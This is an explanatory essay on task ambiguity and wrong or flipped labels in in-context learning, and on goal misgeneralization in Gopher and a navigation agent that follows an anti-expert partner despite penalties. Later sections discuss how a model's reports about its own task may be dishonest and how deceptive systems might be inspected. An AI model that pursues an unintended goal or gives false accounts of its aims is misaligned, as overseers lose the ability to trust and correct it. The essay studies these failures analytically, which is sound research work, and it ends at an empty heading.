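Examples that identified the task gave higher accuracy than ambiguous ones in every comparison, so these newer models still depend heavily on how well the examples specify the task. Going from two to eight ambiguous examples helped the smaller model slightly and didn't help the larger one. With more examples, the accuracy gap between the identifying and ambiguous sets grew sharply in the sport task, but either stayed about the same or shrank in the other task.

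We can't tell from the results which wrong rule the models followed, because Tong and colleagues count only exact matches with one designated answer. A model that names a country's most popular sport instead of its traditional one has followed a sensible rule, but it gets the same score as a model that has no information about the country.

### When more examples can outweigh an instruction

An instruction can also point to a different task from the examples. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, consider a writer of Indian English who uses "revert" to mean "reply", while the model's training on code has linked the word mainly with "undo". If a single instruction comes before the examples, the probability of the whole prompt under a given task is:

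P(prompt | task) = P(instruction | task) × P(query | task) × P(example 1 | task) × P(example 2 | task) × ...

The instruction contributes one factor, and each example adds another. If the examples fit "reply" better than "undo", enough of them will outweigh the misleading instruction. If the instruction never occurred with the intended task in training, however, its factor would be zero, so the argument needs an extra assumption. The researchers replace this zero with a positive value extrapolated from familiar instructions, and the result applies to a real model only to the extent that the model behaves like this extrapolation.

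In the earlier paper, Tong and colleagues gave the larger Qwen model addition problems in which they had replaced every plus sign with a multiplication sign but kept the sums as answers. With few examples, the sign strongly influenced the model's output. As the number of examples rose towards fifty, that influence faded and the model's confidence in the correct sum recovered. When the wrong sign changed from one example to the next, its influence persisted.

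This route would not have helped Gopher. The proof assumes that examples of different tasks have different probability distributions, but Gopher's two candidate rules produce identical dialogues whenever there are two unknowns.

### Asking which task the user wants

When examples fit two tasks, the natural response is to ask the user which one is right. Gopher instead asked for a number it had already been given, which did not settle what it should do when there are no unknowns.

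A question is worth asking only if some possible answer would change what the system does next. Suppose a system gives its preferred task a probability *p*, a question costs *c*, and doing the wrong task costs *L*. If the user's answer settles the matter, asking pays when:

(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*

If doing the wrong task is ten times as bad as asking a question, the system should ask whenever *p* is below 90%. Asking "What's 6?" is never worthwhile, because the answer is certain in advance.

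A weakness of the rule is that it uses the system's own estimate of *p*. A model with a strong bias towards one feature may assign a very high probability to the wrong task and therefore not ask. If the biases that Si and colleagues measured work this way, models would ask least often when their bias conflicts with what the user wants.

Tamkin and colleagues distinguish task ambiguity from the kind studied in most earlier research on ambiguity in language, including work on clarifying questions in search and conversation. In that research, the task is usually clear but the input is ambiguous, as when a search phrase has two meanings. A system that can ask which meaning a user intended may not detect that it has misunderstood its whole task.

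None of the experiments on labels, sports and people tested whether models ask clarifying questions. The models had to choose a label or name an answer, so even a model that could recognise the ambiguity had to guess. Tong and colleagues' two sets of examples would suit such a test, because both sets use the same test questions. Given the option to ask about the task, a good model would ask often when the examples are ambiguous and rarely when they identify the task.

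Counting questions would not be enough, however, because an assistant can ask about a detail while taking the task for granted. In an example from Shah and colleagues, Alice asks a restaurant-booking assistant during the pandemic to arrange a meeting with Bob. The version they want asks whether she would like to meet in person or online, while the version with a misgeneralized goal asks whether to book a table at a Thai restaurant.

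### Whether a prompt counts as training

Gopher's redundant questions qualify as goal misgeneralization only if its prompt can count as training, even though the prompt left its weights unchanged.

One argument in favour is that in-context learning does the same job as training. Si and colleagues define a learning algorithm as anything that turns labelled examples into a rule for labelling new ones, and a language model with a prompt fits this definition. Shah and colleagues intend their account to cover any learning process, even one as simple as the flight-booking assistant's.

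However, Shah and colleagues write in a footnote to the same paper that the training dataset consists of the inputs "over which losses and gradients are calculated". Nobody calculated either for Gopher's ten dialogues. The dialogues were also not feedback in the usual sense, because nobody scored anything Gopher did in them. On this narrower reading, Gopher's training was its pretraining, where the objective was to predict the next words in ordinary text.

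The redundant question may not be a mistake if the objective is to predict text. If ten dialogues in a document each begin with a question from the computer, another question is a reasonable prediction for the eleventh. Gopher may have been predicting text competently, as its developers trained it to do, when the user wanted it to calculate. The fault would then be that mismatch, which is closer to a flawed objective than to goal misgeneralization.

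The experiments on steering also suggest that models treat a prompt differently from ordinary training data. A standard classifier trained from scratch learns the same thing whether its two labels are called 0 and 1 or "short" and "long". In a prompt, the label names sometimes had more effect than examples that fit only one of the possible tasks. Si and colleagues take this as a sign that in-context learning may work partly by recognising a familiar task. The examples would then serve both as hints about which known task the user means and as data for learning a new one.

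The navigation agent doesn't raise this difficulty, because training with expert partners changed its weights. For Gopher, it is safer to say that the model inferred the wrong task from underspecified examples and made too little use of a description that would have corrected it. The label would be uncontroversial if engineers had fine-tuned Gopher on thousands of dialogues with two unknowns and it then asked for the value of 6. The habit would then be in its weights and might persist even if the prompt included a dialogue without unknowns.

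## Language models given wrong examples

Examples can also point clearly to one task when the user wants another. Researchers study this by giving language models examples with wrong labels. In this invented prompt, someone has labelled four film reviews and wants a label for the fifth:

| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| A gorgeous film with a perfect ending | Negative |
| Two hours I will never get back | Positive |
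| The whole cast is wonderful | Negative |
| Dull, loud and far too long | Positive |
| I laughed from start to finish | ? |

The answer is "Positive" if the labels have their ordinary meaning and "Negative" if they follow the pattern in the examples. Which is correct depends on why the examples are labeled this way. The user may have swapped the labels by accident and want the real sentiment. Or the user may be screening reviews for complaints and using "positive" to mean that a complaint was found, as in a medical test. In that case "Negative" is correct, because the fifth review contains no complaint.

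More examples would not help the model choose between the two explanations, because both predict exactly the same labels. The ratio in Bayes' rule is therefore 1, and the odds are the same after forty reviews as after four. The examples do make careless slips an unlikely explanation. If a labeller gets one review in ten wrong at random, the chance of four wrong labels in a row is 1 in 10,000. The examples could therefore make it almost certain that the labels are reversed without showing whether the user wants a reversed answer.

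### Random labels

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) was the first large study, and it used random labels instead of reversed ones. The researchers tested six language models, the largest being GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, on up to 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions, with sixteen examples in each prompt. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered performance by only 0 to 5 percentage points for nearly all models. The researchers concluded that examples help mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text and the format, and that the model may have learned the task itself during pretraining.

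Random labels are a weak test of whether a model uses labels, though. When there are two possible labels, about half of the random ones are right by chance. Eight right labels and eight wrong ones cancel out for the earlier Bayesian learner that expects one label in ten to be wrong. This learner answers from its prior even though it uses every label.

Min and colleagues also tested prompts in which all sixteen labels were wrong, so the errors would not cancel out. On multiple-choice tasks, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, kept 97% of the benefit of having examples, but on classification it lost nearly 10 points. This may be because reversed labels form an alternative rule, whereas wrong answers to unrelated questions don't. MetaICL, a model with extra training in learning from examples, kept 92% of the benefit even on classification, so it seems to have been mostly unaffected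 by which label went with which text.

*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) re-examined these experiments and found that wrong labels did affect performance in some settings. Min and colleagues themselves report that random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial news.

### Flipped labels and model size

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped a growing share of the example labels in six two-label tasks, with sixteen examples of each label. They scored answers against the original labels, so a model that ignores the examples keeps its usual score and one that follows flipped labels perfectly scores 0%.

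Text-Davinci-002 scored 90.3% when all the labels were correct and 22.5% when all were flipped, so it followed the flipped labels in roughly three-quarters of the tests. The GPT-3 models without instruction training, including the one with 175 billion parameters, dropped only to about 50%. Given flipped examples, they stopped relying on the labels' usual meanings but didn't adopt the flipped ones.

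When the examples had flipped labels, the accuracy of Google's PaLM models, measured against the correct labels, fell as low as 31%. Versions of PaLM trained to follow instructions never fell below chance, which means they failed to follow the flipped labels. Yet they were better than the original models at learning labels without a relevant meaning, such as "foo" and "bar", by 9.6 points at 8 billion parameters. The instruction-trained versions could therefore learn from examples, but the usual meanings of "positive" and "negative" kept them from following flipped labels.

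Wei and colleagues treat following flipped labels as an ability that appears in large models. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) offers a theory that treats it as a weakness. In this theory, smaller models concentrate on the most important features of a text, while larger models also cover less important ones, which makes them more sensitive to noise in the examples.

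### Reading the answer layer by layer

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, investigated how the wrong answer develops inside the network. A transformer processes a prompt in a stack of layers. At the last position in the prompt, it holds a long list of numbers, the hidden state *h*, and each layer adds something to it. After the final layer, *L*, the network rescales this list and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, *W*, to get a score for every word or word fragment it could produce next:

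final scores = *W* × rescaled(*h* after layer *L*)

A method known as the logit lens applies the same step to the hidden state after an earlier layer, ℓ:

scores at layer ℓ = *W* × rescaled(*h* after layer ℓ)

This gives the prediction the network would make if the remaining layers added nothing. The table shows a possible readout for the fifth film review, using made-up numbers. The last column is based on only the two labels.

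| After layer | Score for "Positive" | Score for "Negative" | Probability of "Positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 15 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 73% |
| 25 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 12% |

Halawi and colleagues used this method on eleven models and fourteen datasets, with up to 40 examples per prompt. In the prompts with wrong examples, they gave every text in a class the same wrong label. In the early layers, accuracy was similar whether the examples were right or wrong. In GPT-J, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. After that, accuracy kept improving with correct examples and declined with wrong ones, which the researchers call "overthinking".

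They also removed different parts of the later layers. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions in the prompt, while the other main component, the MLP, works on each position separately. These are GPT-J's average accuracies:

| Parts of GPT-J in use | Correct examples | Wrong examples | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 65.5% | 37.4% | 28.1 |
| No layers after 16 | 64.0% | 47.7% | 16.3 |
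| No attention heads after layer 16 | 64.5% | 47.6% | 16.9 |
| No MLPs after layer 16 | 65.8% | 38.0% | 27.9 |

The late attention heads account for almost all of the improvement from stopping early, but more than half of the gap is already there after layer 16. The middle layers favour the right answer more than the final layer does, but the wrong examples have affected them too. The improvement was also largest in GPT-J, where stopping early raised accuracy with wrong examples by 10 points. The increase was less than 3 points in GPT2-XL and less than 1 in GPT-NeoX, where the standard errors were about 1.5 points.

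### The heads that copy labels

If a model copies wrong labels, some of its attention heads should attend from the new text to the labels of similar examples. Halawi and colleagues searched for these heads using a toy dataset with labels such as "sport" for every vegetable. They scored each head by its attention to the labels of examples in the same class as the new text, minus its attention to the other labels divided by the number of other classes. Given "beet", a high-scoring head attends to the word "sport" after "tomato", "garlic" and "kale".

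They then set the output of GPT-J's five highest-scoring heads, about 1% of the total, to zero. This narrowed the gap between correct and wrong examples by an average of 38.9% over the fourteen datasets, with little loss when the examples were correct. Removing five random heads made little difference. This is better evidence than the layer readout because the researchers changed the network and its answers changed. They chose the heads using only the toy dataset, so the selection does not explain the improvement on the other datasets.

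But most of the gap remained. Other parts of the network may contribute to it, or setting a head to zero may disrupt the layers after it, as Halawi and colleagues acknowledge. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) links sensitivity to corrupted examples in a newer model, Qwen3-4B, to heads in the early and middle layers as well as the final ones.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) describes the copying in more detail, in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Attention heads in the middle layers write the class of each example's text into the position of its label. When the model reaches the new text, "reader" heads in the upper layers find the labels whose stored class matches that of the new text and copy them.

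The heads that Halawi and colleagues removed from GPT-J fit the description of readers. If they are readers, they are part of the ordinary mechanism for learning from examples and have no special connection with falsehood. The same mechanism lets a model learn that "foo" means a good review. Gao and Gao removed the 189 heads they had identified in an instruction-trained Qwen model, and its performance on invented labels fell as much as if they had removed every head. GPT-J probably lost little performance on correct examples when its heads were removed because the meaning of the words leads to the same answer.

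### How newer models weigh examples against word meaning

Gao and Gao also measured how strongly examples and word meaning each influence the answer. They gave models twelve examples and calculated a margin, the logarithm of how many times more probable the label that fits the examples is than the other label. With ordinary labels, the examples and the meaning of the words favour the same answer. With flipped labels, they oppose each other:

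ordinary margin = *R* + *P*

flipped margin = *R* − *P*

*R* is the part that follows the examples, and *P* is the part that follows word meaning. The two margins are enough to calculate *R* and *P*. The table gives the results for four sizes of Qwen3.

| Parameters | Ordinary margin | Flipped margin | *R* | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
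| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

A margin of 1.05 means the flipped label is about 2.9 times as probable as the ordinary one. Word meaning has more influence in larger models, but the influence of examples grows faster. Larger models also have a stronger set of heads that suppress the influence of word meaning.

The pattern matches what Wei and colleagues found, but it now appears in smaller models. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model leans towards flipped labels after twelve examples, whereas GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, only reached chance after 32. The comparison is rough because the tasks and measures differ. Instruction training also had a different effect than it did in PaLM. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, it increased both *R* and *P* by a factor of about 2.5, leaving their ratio almost unchanged.

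*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) reports a less favourable result from eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, tested on up to eight examples. With eight correct examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labelled 92.5% of a set of film reviews correctly. With eight examples that had flipped labels, it scored 47.4%, so it followed the examples about half the time. Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size cannot flip their labels, and cites a "semantic override rate" of zero. But that rate counts answers that match both the true label and its flipped version, which is impossible, so it would be zero even for a model that followed every flipped label.

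Eight examples may be too few. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that a model needed substantially more examples to adopt flipped labels for financial news than to adopt a persona. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that all the models it tested could learn flipped labels, including two with just over a billion parameters. These results seem to conflict with *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), which concluded that examples cannot overcome the label relationships a model learned in pretraining. The newer measurements fit better with an influence of pretraining that lasts but can be overcome, since *P* stays large in Qwen even when *R* exceeds it.

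### Telling the model what the labels mean

A user who has relabelled the categories on purpose could say so in the prompt. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*. They attached the written definitions of categories in three collections of political texts to different labels, so the definition of a march might appear under the label "rally".

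Without any examples, Mistral-7B followed the new definitions for 10.8% of protest reports and kept to the original labels for 55.8%. A much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, followed the new definitions for 24.5% in a smaller test. Training the models further on the original data made them keep to the original labels more often.

The labels on the examples strongly affected whether Mistral-7B followed new definitions. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.021 and 0.025 for following them when the examples kept their original labels, and between 0.485 and 0.704 when the same examples were relabelled to match the new definitions. Correct definitions only partly protected against wrong examples. On reports of political violence, Mistral-7B scored 0.774 when definitions and examples were both correct, and 0.455 when the examples had the wrong labels.

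In the film-review prompt, adding a sentence that defines "positive" as "contains a complaint" would probably work well, because it agrees with the examples. If the user had swapped the labels by accident, a sentence asking for ordinary sentiment would conflict with all four examples and might not be enough to override them.

### The same answer as success and failure

Researchers have to decide which answer counts as correct, and they have decided differently:

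| Study | What the model receives | How the researchers treat following it |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Flipped labels | An ability |
| Halawi and colleagues | Consistently swapped labels | Harmful imitation |
| *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* | Flipped labels | The correct answer |
| *Humans Hallucinate Too* | A random label for the very text in question | Undesirable |

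The last study, *Humans Hallucinate Too* (2025), instructs models to copy a label already in the prompt. It treats a failure to copy as a sign that the label may be wrong, so a model does better on this test by not following the instruction.

Each of these choices is reasonable but assumes something about the user. Halawi and colleagues imagine an inexperienced programmer who consistently uses the wrong method name and wants the model to use the right one. But a programmer who had renamed the method in their own code would want the model to copy the examples.

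This objection applies less to prompts without a consistent rule. Halawi and colleagues also tested GPT-J with random labels and with half the labels correct. With 40 examples, accuracy was 15 and 12 points lower, respectively, than with correct labels, and stopping early helped here too. Probably no user would want those errors, since the examples don't define another way of labelling the texts.

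This difficulty doesn't arise with the anti-expert in the navigation game, because the scoring rule determines which order is correct, whatever the partner was trying to do, and the penalties give the agent evidence about that order independent of its partner. The film-review prompt has no equivalent of those penalties. The user's wishes determine what is correct, and the labels are the model's main evidence of those wishes. The four labels can accurately show what the user wants even if they describe the films wrongly.

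### Whether the model "knows" the right answer

Halawi and colleagues began by conjecturing that a model given wrong examples "knows" the right answer but imitates the examples and "says" the wrong one. Their readout, the logit lens, gives this some support. They compare it with a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to extract an answer from the hidden state. A probe may find information that has no effect on the model's output. The logit lens reads the hidden state the way the model's own output step does, so a correct reading from it is better evidence for the conjecture.

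*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the readout assumes the middle layers store information in the format the output step expects, and that it reveals correlations rather than causes. According to *PatchLens* (2026), it shows what information is present at a layer, not what the model uses. GPT-J never gives an answer at layer 16 itself, and the researchers produce one by cutting off the rest of the network.

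The middle-layer answer also seems to depend on the label words. When Halawi and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" for film reviews, stopping early no longer gave better-than-chance accuracy with wrong examples. They take this as evidence that the model is not just learning to relabel the classes, because it would then treat both pairs of labels alike. The result also suggests a modest reading of what the model "knows", which is that it associated favourable reviews with the word "positive" before it read the prompt. It had no such association with "A", and the examples alone determine whether "A" means a good review.

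Late layers can also lower accuracy when no example is wrong. Halawi and colleagues found that stopping at an earlier layer helped on most datasets even with correct examples. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), models asked to count characters had the correct count internally, but the last two layers suppressed it in favour of a wrong one. A right answer in the middle layers followed by a wrong output is therefore not a reliable sign that a model is imitating wrong examples.

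A model that correctly understood a deliberate relabelling could show the same pattern. It might first register that the fifth review is favourable and then, in later layers, convert this into the user's code. Similarly, a person screening reviews for complaints might recognise a happy viewer and then write "negative", meaning that the review contains no complaint. That would be the right answer for the task, even though the person knew the review was favourable.

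## Whether behaviour can tell a false belief from a wrong goal

A person who labels a favourable film review "negative" may have misread the review or may be using the word in a special sense, and the label alone doesn't show which. Similarly, the navigation agent that follows an anti-expert could have a mistaken belief about its partner or a goal that nobody intended, and we can't tell which from its path alone.

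### Three explanations

The agent may be trying to score points while falsely believing that its partner is a reliable guide. In training, its reward depended only on its own visits to spheres, so copying its partner increased its reward only by helping it score.

The agent's developers, Bhoopchand and colleagues, come closest to this view, though they don't claim that the agent holds a mistaken opinion of its partner. They write that the agent's memory builds a "belief-state representation" of the task, and that training makes it capable of approximately Bayes-optimal copying. They find it "unsurprising" that the agent keeps copying a wrong demonstration, given that its partners in training were near-perfect. But they also call the case "objective misgeneralisation", another term for goal misgeneralization, and they leave open whether agents trained like this can represent other players'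 beliefs and intentions.

Alternatively, training may have taught the agent to copy for its own sake. Shah and colleagues give its intended goal as "Navigate to rewarding points" and the goal it actually pursued as "Imitate demonstration". The best argument for this explanation is that reinforcement strengthens whatever tends to come before reward, and copying repeatedly did. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* describes an agent learning to copy by "correlating improved expected return with the ability to reproduce the other agent's behaviour". The goal of copying would have earned as much reward in training as the goal of reaching rewarding points. It may also be easier to learn, because it doesn't require an estimate of how reliable the partner is.

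Alternatively, the network may have no separate beliefs and goals, in which case the question has no answer. The memory's output, which the developers call the "belief", goes to one part of the network that chooses movements and to another that estimates future reward. The design doesn't require the choice of movement to depend on the estimate, and it sets no boundary between information and aims. Friedl and colleagues caution that AI systems in general may not have interpretable beliefs. However, a network can develop separate parts that nobody designed, so the layout alone doesn't establish that this one lacks separate beliefs and goals.

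### The intentional stance

Shah and colleagues can call imitation the agent's goal without choosing among these explanations, because their definition of a goal draws on Dennett's intentional stance, which only treats a system as if it had beliefs and aims. The definition is easy to apply because it only requires watching what the system does. Under this definition, there is also no single goal for behaviour to reveal, since a system's goal can change with its surroundings.

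An observer who takes the intentional stance explains an action by the agent's beliefs and goals together, so a strange action can be blamed on either. To identify the goal, the observer must first decide what the agent believes. One natural assumption is that the agent knows whatever its inputs make plain. Those inputs include the penalties, so the agent would know that its partner is wrong, and only an odd goal could explain why it keeps following. Another natural assumption is that the agent believes what its training taught it about partners, in which case the same behaviour looks like misplaced trust.

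Background knowledge usually lets us tell whether a person's mistake comes from a false belief or a wrong goal. When a driver follows her satnav into three dead ends in a row, her passengers conclude that she trusts it too much, not that she likes obeying it, because they know what drivers want. Nobody has comparable knowledge of a newly trained network's goals.

### When an agent that wants points acts like an imitator

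Let *p* be the probability that the agent gives to its partner being right. The next sphere on the partner's route earns 1 point if the partner is right and costs 1 point if it is wrong. For an agent that wants points, the expected values are:

following = *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1

standing still = 0

An imitator values following at +1 and standing still at 0, whatever *p* is.

| *p* | Value of following, agent that wants points | Value of following, imitator |
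|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 0.9 | +0.8 | +1 |
| 0.6 | +0.2 | +1 |
| 0.4 | −0.2 | +1 |
| 0.1 | −0.8 | +1 |

Both agents follow as long as *p* is above one half. Their behaviour differs only if *p* falls below that, and in the anti-expert test only the run of penalties could lower it that far. If training has fixed *p* at 1, for example by giving bad partners a prior of zero, the agent that wants points still values following at +1 after any number of penalties, so this choice can't distinguish it from an imitator.

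The threshold of one half applies to an agent that can only follow or stand still. An agent that can also find the order by trial should stop following its partner sooner. By the earlier estimate, it needs at most five penalties to find the order of five spheres, so over 24 spheres it would score at least 19 − 5 = 14. Following the partner throughout would score 24 × (2*p* − 1), which is less than 14 when *p* is below about 79%.

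If the agent leaves after a few penalties, that rules out a pure imitator, but not an agent that wants both points and imitation. If such an agent values each copied step at *w* in addition to any points, following is worth *w* + 2*p* − 1, and the agent leaves when *p* drops below (1 − *w*)/2. Strong trust and a strong desire to copy can therefore produce the same delay.

The next table compares two such agents, using the earlier made-up figures in which each penalty multiplies by 99 the odds that an agent's partner is an anti-expert. One agent cares only about points and starts with odds of one to a million. The other values copying at *w* = 0.99 and starts with odds of one to 10,000.

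| Penalties so far | Value of following, points only | Value of following, points and copying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.99 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.97 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 4 | −0.98 | −0.01 |

Both agents leave after the fourth penalty, although one of them cares about copying almost as much as about points. The time at which an agent leaves is a single number, so an observer can't use it to work out both the agent's trust and how much it cares about copying.

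### What persistence under penalties shows

Shah and colleagues write that the agent follows the anti-expert "despite receiving negative rewards", and that this demonstrates an unintended goal. Their implicit argument is that the agent can see the penalties and would leave if it wanted points, so it must want something else because it stays.

The weak step in this argument is the assumption that an agent that wants points would leave its partner. It would leave only if penalties lowered its trust in that partner. As an earlier section explained, training may have taught this agent that a penalty means it has copied badly, or that it can ignore penalties while a partner is in view. In either case, the agent could want only points and still never leave.

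Bayes' rule shows how much the persistence is worth as evidence:

posterior odds of a wrong goal = prior odds × P(stays | wrong goal) / P(stays | false belief)

An imitator almost certainly stays, so the numerator is close to 1. The denominator is the chance that an agent that wants points and has met only experts stays through a long run of penalties, and nobody has measured it. If that chance is 10%, staying multiplies the odds of a wrong goal over a false belief by about ten. If it is 90%, the odds rise by only about a tenth.

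The remark that the result is unsurprising doesn't favour either explanation, because we would expect training with near-perfect partners to produce misplaced trust in a partner just as much as a goal of copying one.

By the earlier calculation, an agent would have left after a handful of spheres if it wanted points, had some initial doubt about its partner and counted each penalty as strong evidence against that partner. This agent persisted, so something is wrong with how it responds to penalties, but the fault could lie in either what it concludes from them or how much it cares about them.

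### A theorem about behaviour and preferences

The same difficulty arises for anyone who tries to work out what a person wants from what the person does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide the source of behaviour into two parts. A *reward* gives what the person wants, and a *planner* turns any reward into a policy:

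planner(reward) = policy

The planner contains all of the person's rationality and errors, including false beliefs. If the navigation agent wants points but trusts its partner too much, it has the intended reward and a flawed planner, whereas if it wants to imitate, it has an unintended reward and a good planner.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the agent's entire policy. Even then, for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. A planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy is enough to prove this. An agent that follows its partner could therefore want points, penalties or anything else.

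Watching a person do more tasks narrowed down the reward in earlier results, but those results assumed that the person acts optimally. Without that assumption, more tasks may not help.

A machine that acts on someone's behalf could serve that person very badly. Whatever policy it adopts, its regret (the shortfall from the best achievable reward) would be at least half of the worst possible under some reward that the observations cannot rule out.

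### Whether a preference for simplicity helps

A planner that ignores its input looks contrived, and scientists usually deal with contrived explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They describe three strange planner-reward pairs that do well by this measure. Here they are for an agent that always follows its partner:

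| Planner | Reward | What the agent is like |
|---|---|---|
| Does the same thing whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Wants nothing and follows anyway |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for following, 0 otherwise | Wants to do exactly what it does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for following, 0 otherwise | Wants to do anything else and always fails |

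The pairs in the table are among the simplest that fit the behaviour. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to produce the policy, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. Each pair in the table needs only that shortest program and a few extra lines.

Preferring simpler explanations also fails to distinguish a sensible pairing of reward and planner from one in which both are reversed. An agent that wants points and pursues them fairly well behaves just like one that wants to lose points and pursues that goal very badly, and the second description is only slightly longer.

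The middle row of the table is the imitator from the earlier calculation, with +1 for following and 0 for standing still. Simplicity gives little reason to prefer the wrong-goal explanation, because "it wants nothing and follows anyway" explains the agent's path about as simply as "it wants to imitate".

The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, because one could design a language in which the sensible pair is a single symbol. It also shows only that the strange pairs are close to the minimum complexity. It is still a conjecture that the sensible pair is much more complex, and Armstrong and Mindermann call their arguments for it "mostly qualitative". One argument is that a sensible account of a person has to put numbers on every bias and explain details such as why irrelevant figures seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They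 add that people disagree about which choices are rational, and that centuries of work on human rationality have produced no simple recipe.

One objection to these arguments is that the sensible pair could be very complex and still be the shortest program for the behaviour, because the behaviour is complex too. The strange pairs have to be built from the policy, so they would then be slightly longer. The arguments also seem to prove too much. Few people think simplicity is useless in physics, even though a physicist could replace the laws of nature with a single law that lists every event in the history of the universe.

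The objection weakens the conjecture but not the theorem or the mirror image. One reply is that a sensible pair also determines which of a person's actions are mistakes, and there is no known simple procedure for inferring this from behaviour. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post by one of the theorem's two authors, adds that ties matter more between sets of preferences than between scientific theories. Two theories that make the same predictions for all possible data are equally useful for prediction, but a machine that serves people has to choose which set of preferences to act on.

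Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People must share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about each other's mistakes. The passengers in the car used one when they assumed that the driver wanted to arrive.

### What the theorem means for a trained agent

The theorem is less discouraging for the navigation agent than for people, because it concerns an observer who already knows the whole policy, and researchers have watched this agent in only a few kinds of situation. An agent that trusts its partner and one that wants to imitate may act alike with an anti-expert but differently elsewhere. The theorem doesn't rule out learning how the agent acts in those other situations.

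If researchers knew what the agent would do in every situation, they could predict all of its failures without deciding what its goal is. Armstrong and Mindermann need the reward itself because they have in mind a machine that serves a person's wishes. That reason doesn't apply to the navigation agent, since nobody intends to serve its goal.

Engineers also have evidence that the theorem leaves out, because they can inspect the agent's weights, change its inputs and look up how they trained it, as the next section discusses. That evidence also needs interpretation, but it can favour one explanation even when the agent's path through the spheres does not.

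### The model that asks "What's 6?"

Shah and colleagues say that Gopher's intended goal was to compute the expression with minimal user interaction, and that the goal it pursued was to ask questions and then compute. Three explanations are again possible. Gopher may have wanted to do what the user wanted but been wrong about what that was. It may have valued asking questions for its own sake. Or it may have only continued a pattern in text, with no belief about the user and no goal beyond producing the next words.

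Let *q* be the probability Gopher assigns to the user wanting an opening question even when nothing is unknown. Suppose doing what the user wants is worth +1 and doing the opposite is worth −1. For a model whose goal is to help the user, asking has an expected value of 2*q* − 1 and answering at once has an expected value of 1 − 2*q*, so it asks whenever *q* is above one half. A model whose goal is asking itself always asks, so one redundant question is not enough to tell the two models apart.

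Gopher's behaviour is even less informative than the navigation agent's, because Gopher received no penalty or complaint that it could have ignored. When it asked for the value of 6, the user replied "6", as a user who wanted an opening question might.

Gopher asked even though the written description of the task called for an immediate answer, but this does not show that it had a wrong goal. That conclusion assumes that Gopher used the description to work out what the user wanted, when it may have given much more weight to the ten examples. The argument about penalties has the same weak step.

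The dialogues do count against a different false belief, that all plain numbers are unknowns. A model with that belief would have asked about both numbers in each problem. Gopher asked about the 6 in 6 + 2 and the 8 in 9 − 8, but used the 2 and the 9 without asking.

Unlike the navigation agent, a language model can answer a question about what it believes its task is. But its answer is also behaviour, and it might be false. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy that gives feedback only on behaviour is guaranteed to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. Such answers may still be useful, but an observer needs a separate reason to trust them.

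### Which remedies should work

If the agent has a false belief, convincing information should be enough to change its behaviour. In an example from Friedl and colleagues, a system answers questions about the weather using reports from a station, then learns that the station's wind gauge has jammed and always shows no wind. If its score depends on the actual weather, a fully capable system stops repeating "no wind" and estimates the wind from the station's other measurements. A system whose goal was to repeat the report would keep answering "no wind", though both would have given the same answer before learning about the fault.

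A warning that the partner is unreliable could also help an agent that wants points, if the agent can understand the warning and is capable of doubt. It would not help an imitator. If *p* is fixed at 1, the warning fails even for the agent that wants points, and engineers have to retrain that agent although its goal is fine.

Retraining with some bad partners could fix the agent whether it has a false belief or a wrong goal. An agent that wants points would have a reason to doubt its partner, and an imitator would no longer score well by copying every partner. Designers can therefore retrain the agent without first knowing which explanation is right. They do need to know if they can only change the agent's inputs, or if they want to predict whether the repair will hold outside the new training conditions.

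Some remedies depend on the system knowing that it is doing something unwanted. Shah and colleagues discuss inspecting a model's internal computation for such knowledge, and using other models, which may share its weights, to expose its faults. They aim these methods at deceptive systems, whose behaviour makes sense only if they know what their designers wanted. An agent that mistakenly trusts a bad partner lacks that knowledge, so an inspection could find nothing while the agent keeps losing points.

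### What to expect in new situations

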